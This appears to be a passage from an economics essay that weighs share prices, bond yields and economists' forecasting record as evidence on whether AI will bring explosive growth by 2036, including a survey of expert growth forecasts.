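High prices for AI shares could even be a sign of fear. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, argues that investors buy them as insurance against losing their income to AI. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything after the preface from his outline, so readers should treat the details with some caution.)

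In the model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less than before. It cannot buy into the private companies that receive most of the gain, so it buys listed AI shares, whose dividends more than triple in that event. With Chen's γ of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the advance as before, so it will pay a lot beforehand for shares that do well when it is poorer.

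| Yearly chance of the event | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 percent | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1 percent | 26.5 | 13.3 |

The whole effect comes from the insurance motive. If the household kept its share of consumption and so became 50 percent richer, Chen's formula would give both kinds of shares a price-dividend ratio of about 9 at a 1 percent yearly chance of the event, slightly lower than with no chance of it. Extinction risk weakens the motive, because insurance is useless to a household that doesn't survive. If one such event in five killed everyone, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as others relative to dividends, instead of twice as much.

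There is little evidence that investors think this way. Chen's main evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which higher profits could also explain. The model also gives price-dividend ratios between 10 and 27, while the actual ratio for the S&P 500 was about 94 in May 2026. The paper is useful as a warning that the same share price can reflect either hope for AI or fear of it. The falls of November 2026 do not help to distinguish the two, because a political backlash that slows AI reduces both the profits optimists expect and the danger others insure against.

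### Whether investors in bonds and AI disagree

The belief that Wachter and Wachter infer from investment is modest enough to be consistent with ordinary bond yields, so technology companies and bond investors need not disagree about whether AI will be transformative. With γ at 1, an extra 5 percent of GDP spread over ten years adds about half a percentage point to a ten-year real yield, which is less than the uncertainty about what that yield would be without AI.

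Expectations of larger gains from AI may not show up clearly in interest rates either. When Wachter and Wachter assume a risk aversion of 3 and a 4 percent yearly chance of further booms, the safe rate rises from 3.6 percent without AI to 3.8 percent in the moderate scenario and 4.2 percent in the "singularity" scenario. It is also 4.2 percent if AI eventually makes up the whole economy, since savers then face more uncertainty as well as faster growth. Most of the change is in the extra return on shares, which rises by about 3 percentage points in that last case.

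These figures leave out 2029 and 2030, when the paper assumes a 50 percent chance of a boom each year. With AI at 8 percent of output, the paper's formula would raise one-year rates by about 2.5 points for those two years. Averaged over the life of a ten-year bond, that increase is again only half a point. The yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5.08 percent on 2 December, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) attributes the latest rise to jobs data that strengthened expectations of a Federal Reserve rate increase.

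One set of beliefs can therefore explain both markets, namely that AI will be a very profitable technology and that it has some chance, perhaps 10 percent, of bringing explosive growth by 2036. A chance that small would be undetectable in bond yields and would hardly affect how many chips a company buys this year. A 50 percent chance would be much harder to reconcile with bond yields. Managers and savers could also disagree, since a handful of companies make the spending decisions, whereas bond yields depend on savers all over the world.

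Heavy investment is weak evidence for transformative AI. Most paths to it by 2036 would probably include a boom like this one by now, but so would many futures in which AI is only a useful technology. Between 1850 and 1910, for example, Americans built railways on a huge scale while GDP per person grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year. If a boom this size had a 90 percent chance of occurring with transformative AI on the way and a 60 percent chance otherwise (both figures are judgements), it would raise a 20 percent probability of transformative AI to 27 percent. That increase applies only to forecasters who have not yet taken the boom into account, and in late 2026 few can have ignored it.

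## How well economists have forecast breaks in growth

Most economists expect growth over the next few years to stay close to its recent rate, and a sceptic can cite this as expert opinion against explosive growth by 2036. That opinion deserves more weight if economists predicted earlier breaks in growth.

A break in growth can be a recession, in which output falls for a year or two and then usually recovers, or a change in trend growth, which lasts for a decade or more. Explosive growth would be a change in trend, so economists' record of forecasting those changes matters more here. But recessions are far more common, which makes it easier to measure how informative a forecast of normal growth is.

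### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with results in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counted every year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 11.7 percent. In April of the year before, the average private forecast was for falling output in only 5 of the 153. Forecasters missed all 70 recessions before the global financial crisis, including Indonesia's in 1998, when output fell by 13 percent.

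The last column of the table is a calculation from their counts.

| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years | Chance of recession after a forecast of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 11.4 percent |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 10.9 percent |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 5.8 percent |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 3.0 percent |

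A forecast of growth made in April of the year before therefore lowers the chance of a recession only from 11.7 to 11.4 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.03. The ratio is above 4 by October of the recession year, but most of the recession has already happened by then. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than private forecasters. In its April forecasts for the following year, it predicted 6 of the 153 recessions and raised 14 false alarms. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports a wider count, in which the IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of downturns even by the spring of the year they happened.

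An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may lack the information to predict a recession, or may lose more reputation from a false alarm than they gain from a correct warning. Fear of wrongly predicting a recession could not explain why forecasters also miss booms. In years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average, forecasts made in December of that year were still about 1.5 percentage points too low.

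Forecasters also react too slowly to news. When they changed a forecast by 1 point between October and April, they typically changed it by another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. Nordhaus, who devised the singularity tests, described this habit in 1987: "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly."

These numbers all describe central forecasts. A forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance of recession still predicts growth, so economists may have thought a recession possible even when they did not forecast one. But the record shows that a central forecast of normal growth is almost no help in judging whether the next year will be unusual.

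### Three changes in American productivity growth

Productivity in the American nonfarm business sector grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and by 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1996, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025). Growth then returned to 2.9 percent for about ten years before slowing to 1.6 percent until 2022. These periods are easy to see now. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected what forecasters believed about the trend at the time.

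In 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend productivity growth at 2.8 percent a year. Growth slowed in 1973, but the council lowered its estimate gradually, to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Academic economists were no faster, and a consensus that productivity growth had slowed began to form only in the late 1970s.

The speed-up of the 1990s also took several years to appear in forecasts. The table gives estimates of trend growth, in percent a year, from the Council, the Congressional Budget Office and the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

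| Early in | Budget Office | Council | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Economists now date the speed-up to between 1995 and 1997, so forecasters caught up three to five years late. Faulty data caused much of the delay. In January 1997, official figures put productivity growth in 1996 at only 0.7 percent. Statisticians had raised that number to 2.5 percent by January 1999, and later that year they also changed how they measured output. Before then, the published figures contained no evidence of a speed-up.

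The professional forecasters' estimate of 2.6 percent in early 2004 was their highest of the decade, and it came just as productivity was slowing again. *Tracking the New Economy*, a 2003 paper by James Kahn and Robert Rich, then at the New York Fed, had introduced a statistical model to spot such changes early. The model assumes that trend productivity growth is always either about 3 percent or about 1.3 percent, and calculates the probability of each. Because productivity is volatile, the model also uses workers' pay and consumer spending per hour worked, which should follow the same trend.

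Kahn and Rich's model would have recognised the 1990s speed-up in productivity growth within two years, using only the figures available at the time. But they designed it after the event, so the slowdown of 2004 was its first real test. From mid-2005 the model showed signs of slower growth for about a year, but these disappeared when the government revised its pay figures upwards. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and put the probability that the economy was in the low-growth state below 5 percent.

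The alarm had been correct. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that the model switched to low growth in August 2007, mainly because data revisions lowered estimated productivity growth over the previous three years. The low-growth signal weakened again after productivity jumped in 2009. In June 2011 the model put the probability of the low-growth state at about 40 percent, and in August, after another revision, at about 90 percent. Although the model was built to detect such changes, it took three years to detect the slowdown and seven to give a stable result.

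Kahn and Rich also tried adding share prices to the model, since these might react to a new trend before output does. But share prices moved too much for other reasons and made the model's estimates less stable, even with hindsight.

Economists may now be in the middle of another such episode. A similar model from the San Francisco Fed (2020) put the probability that the economy had been in a low-growth period at around 75 percent. Productivity has grown faster since then than in the 2010s. Using data through the third quarter of 2024, the Cleveland Fed put the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at 41 percent. Three months earlier, before the national accounts were revised, the same model had indicated low growth.

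### Why forecasters learn slowly

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts of both decades well:

new estimate of trend = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

If trend growth rises by 1.5 percentage points and stays there, a forecaster who follows this rule will have raised their estimate by only 0.7 points after five years.

This slowness may be reasonable. Productivity growth varies from year to year by about as much as its trend changed in 1973 or the 1990s, so one good year is weak evidence of a new trend. A weight of 0.115 is best if yearly changes in the trend have a variance about 1.5 percent as large as that of temporary fluctuations. A forecaster who reacted more strongly would mistake many ordinary booms for changes in the trend.

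The rule is much less useful for an explosive take-off. In the earlier example of a small sector that triples every year, the whole economy grows by 3.0, 4.9, 10.2 and then 24.4 percent. If the initial trend estimate is 2 percent, the rule raises it to only 3.3 percent after the year of 10.2 percent growth. Forecasters would surely have abandoned the rule by then, but they might reasonably have followed it through the first two years, when growth was no faster than in an ordinary boom.

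The rule also assumes that changes in the trend follow a bell curve. If temporary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the trend should move by about 0.2 points in a typical year and 0.6 points over a decade. A rise to 30 percent growth would then be more than 40 standard deviations from normal, which is practically impossible. But that conclusion comes from assuming a bell curve, since no series of ordinary years could establish it. French (2001), in *Estimating changes in trend growth of total factor productivity*, found that the bell curve fits even American history badly. The trend rarely changes, but when it does, as in 1973, it can change by far more than a bell curve allows. The two-state model is also restrictive, because it has no state with growth above about 3 percent.

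Slow learning also weakens the argument from interest rates. In a model by Edge and colleagues, long-term real rates rise only gradually after productivity speeds up, because people at first think the improvement is temporary. The researchers consider this consistent with the late 1990s.

### The case for expecting no change

Economists miss breaks partly because a prediction of one would usually be wrong. American trend productivity growth changed three times between 1947 and 2024. If such changes come at random at that rate, about two-thirds of decades contain none. Even a real change can be hard to confirm. Edge and colleagues tested more than fifty years of nonfarm productivity data for a single break, and a result as strong as theirs would occur about one time in ten even if there had been no break.

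According to Kahn and Rich, some people announced a permanent rise in productivity growth as early as 1997, during the "new economy" of the 1990s, although the published figures did not yet support them. Productivity growth did speed up, as they said, but not permanently. Those who expect AI to transform the economy also rely on what they see of the technology rather than on productivity data. The 1997 forecasts are a reason to take that kind of evidence seriously, but also to doubt the most ambitious conclusions from it, since even the change the optimists correctly foresaw amounted to about 1.5 percentage points a year.

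Outside the richest countries, growth changes more often and by larger amounts. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. Very fast growth usually falls back towards the world average. Periods when GDP per person grew by more than 6 percent a year typically lasted about nine years, though in China and Taiwan they lasted around three decades.

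This gives sceptics a better rule than "no change", namely that unusual growth tends not to last. The rule would still have missed the start of the East Asian booms, because it gives no reason to expect a boom in a poor country with average growth. The booms are weak evidence about AI, because those countries were adopting machines and methods that richer countries already had, and even the fastest grew by roughly 10 percent a year, a third of the explosive rate.

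The Industrial Revolution was the last change in growth on the scale that transformative AI implies. People at the time had no national accounts, which governments began to compile regularly only in the twentieth century. Better statistics might not have helped much, because British output per person grew well below 1 percent a year for the first decades, according to modern estimates. Leading economists of the period, such as Malthus and Ricardo, expected population growth and scarce land to hold living standards down, as they had before industrialization.

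### How much growth long-run forecasts allow for

Some forecasters publish a range for growth instead of a single number. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (2018), Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus combined a survey of experts with a statistical method to forecast growth in world output per person between 2010 and 2100. Their median forecast was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. This was more uncertainty than earlier forecasts included.

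Ten years of 30 percent growth would raise the ninety-year average to about 4.9 percent if growth were 2.1 percent in the other eighty years. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the chance of an average that high is about 0.6 percent. But a distribution with the same standard deviation could give such a boom a 10 percent chance, if uncertainty about average growth from all other sources had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. We therefore cannot tell from the published median and spread which of these chances the experts had in mind.

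*An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) uses data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, and its forecast ranges for the next hundred years are very wide. But those data show how far countries moved apart or caught up after modern growth had begun. They include no example of the whole world changing to a growth rate ten times as high, so the ranges do not measure how likely such a change is.

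### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

The Forecasting Research Institute survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, is the most detailed recent evidence on economists' views. Its median forecast was 2.5 percent growth, while eight of nine official and private forecasts for the same years ranged from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The researchers also asked what would happen if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably. It can outperform all freelance software engineers and shorten years of research to months or days.

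On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave it 12.6 percent. The table shows median forecasts of yearly American growth in that scenario, with a range from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | Growth in 2025–2029 | Growth in 2045–2049 | Range for 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
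| Economists | 3.3 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| Superforecasters | 3.7 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 percent |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.7 percent | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 percent |

The median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent fifteen years after machines surpass people at most tasks. The United States last sustained growth above that rate for a decade between 1992 and 2001. Economists attributed such forecasts to slow adoption, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That last argument assumes there will be no new kind of break in growth, so it isn't separate evidence against one.

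Respondents disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts to disagreement about AI's capabilities. The calculation may miss some of the disagreement about extreme outcomes, because the researchers cut off the growth distributions at 10 percent a year to keep a few answers from dominating the variance. Some experts forecast much faster growth. At least in the rapid scenario, the AI experts' combined distribution reaches the cutoff at its 90th percentile, which means they gave growth of 10 percent or more at least a one in ten chance.

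The respondents may not represent their professions. The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent completed the survey. The final sample has 69 economists, including two from the group of especially well-known economists. Weighting the answers to match the experience and location of the economists invited made little difference, but weighting cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among those who chose to spend about eight hours on the questions.

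Researchers who study explosive growth directly are less confident that it will not happen. The survey paper cites Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 percent if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly. That estimate is conditional and covers a much longer period, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2036.

### A good average record and a ten percent chance

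Recessions occur in about 12 percent of country-years, so they are a convenient test of how forecasters handle an outcome with a probability near 10 percent. In the data of An and colleagues, forecasts made in April of the year before correctly predicted whether output would fall in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88 percent. A rule that never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153. Economists can therefore be right most of the time without being able to recognise the rarer outcome in advance.

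A median forecast can also hide a 10 percent chance of extreme growth. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, if nothing extraordinary happens. Adding a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth raises the median only to about 2.5 percent. The average would rise to more than 5 percent, but most surveys report medians because extreme answers can distort an average.

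The Forecasting Research Institute survey provides more information because it also asked for 90th percentiles. The economists' combined answers gave a 90th percentile of 4.6 percent for growth in 2025–2029, whatever happens to AI. As a group, they therefore considered explosive growth by 2030 very unlikely. The survey's next date is 2050, so it doesn't show how likely they considered explosive growth in the first half of the 2030s.

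The historical record also cannot show that such low probabilities are accurate. World growth has not exploded in any of the twelve complete decades since 1900. If every decade had carried a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of seeing none would still have been 28 percent. The record is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely under a constant forecast of zero as under a constant forecast of 10 percent. It is no evidence against a forecaster who said zero for the twentieth century and says 10 percent now because of AI.

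Economists' expectations of normal growth are probably only weak evidence against transformative AI before 2036. If explosive growth were coming by 2035, most economists would probably still have predicted normal growth in early 2026, since they revised their forecasts only years after past breaks in trend. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 to 1.2 against transformative AI seems reasonable, though this is a judgement. It would lower a starting probability of 20 percent to between 17 and 18.5 percent. Even this reduction partly double-counts the evidence from growth, productivity and interest rates, because economists use the same data.

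A forecaster could instead take a weighted average of economists' probability and their own independent estimate. Suppose economists would give explosive growth by 2036 a 1 percent chance and the forecaster would give it 20 percent. The average falls below 10 percent only if economists get more than about 53 percent of the weight. That is a lot of weight for a profession that took three to seven years to recognise each of the last three changes in American trend growth, though a forecaster with no track record may have good reason to assign it.

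Deferring to economists gives a very different result under the capability definition. The rapid scenario is close to Karnofsky's test of AI that can do most jobs at roughly human cost, and economists gave it an average chance of 14 percent by 2030, six years before the deadline. Respondents were choosing the scenario that fits best, so some of that 14 percent covers AI that falls short of the description. The average may also be higher than the typical answer, because a few confident respondents can raise it. Still, someone who defers to these economists would find it hard to argue that such AI has less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036.
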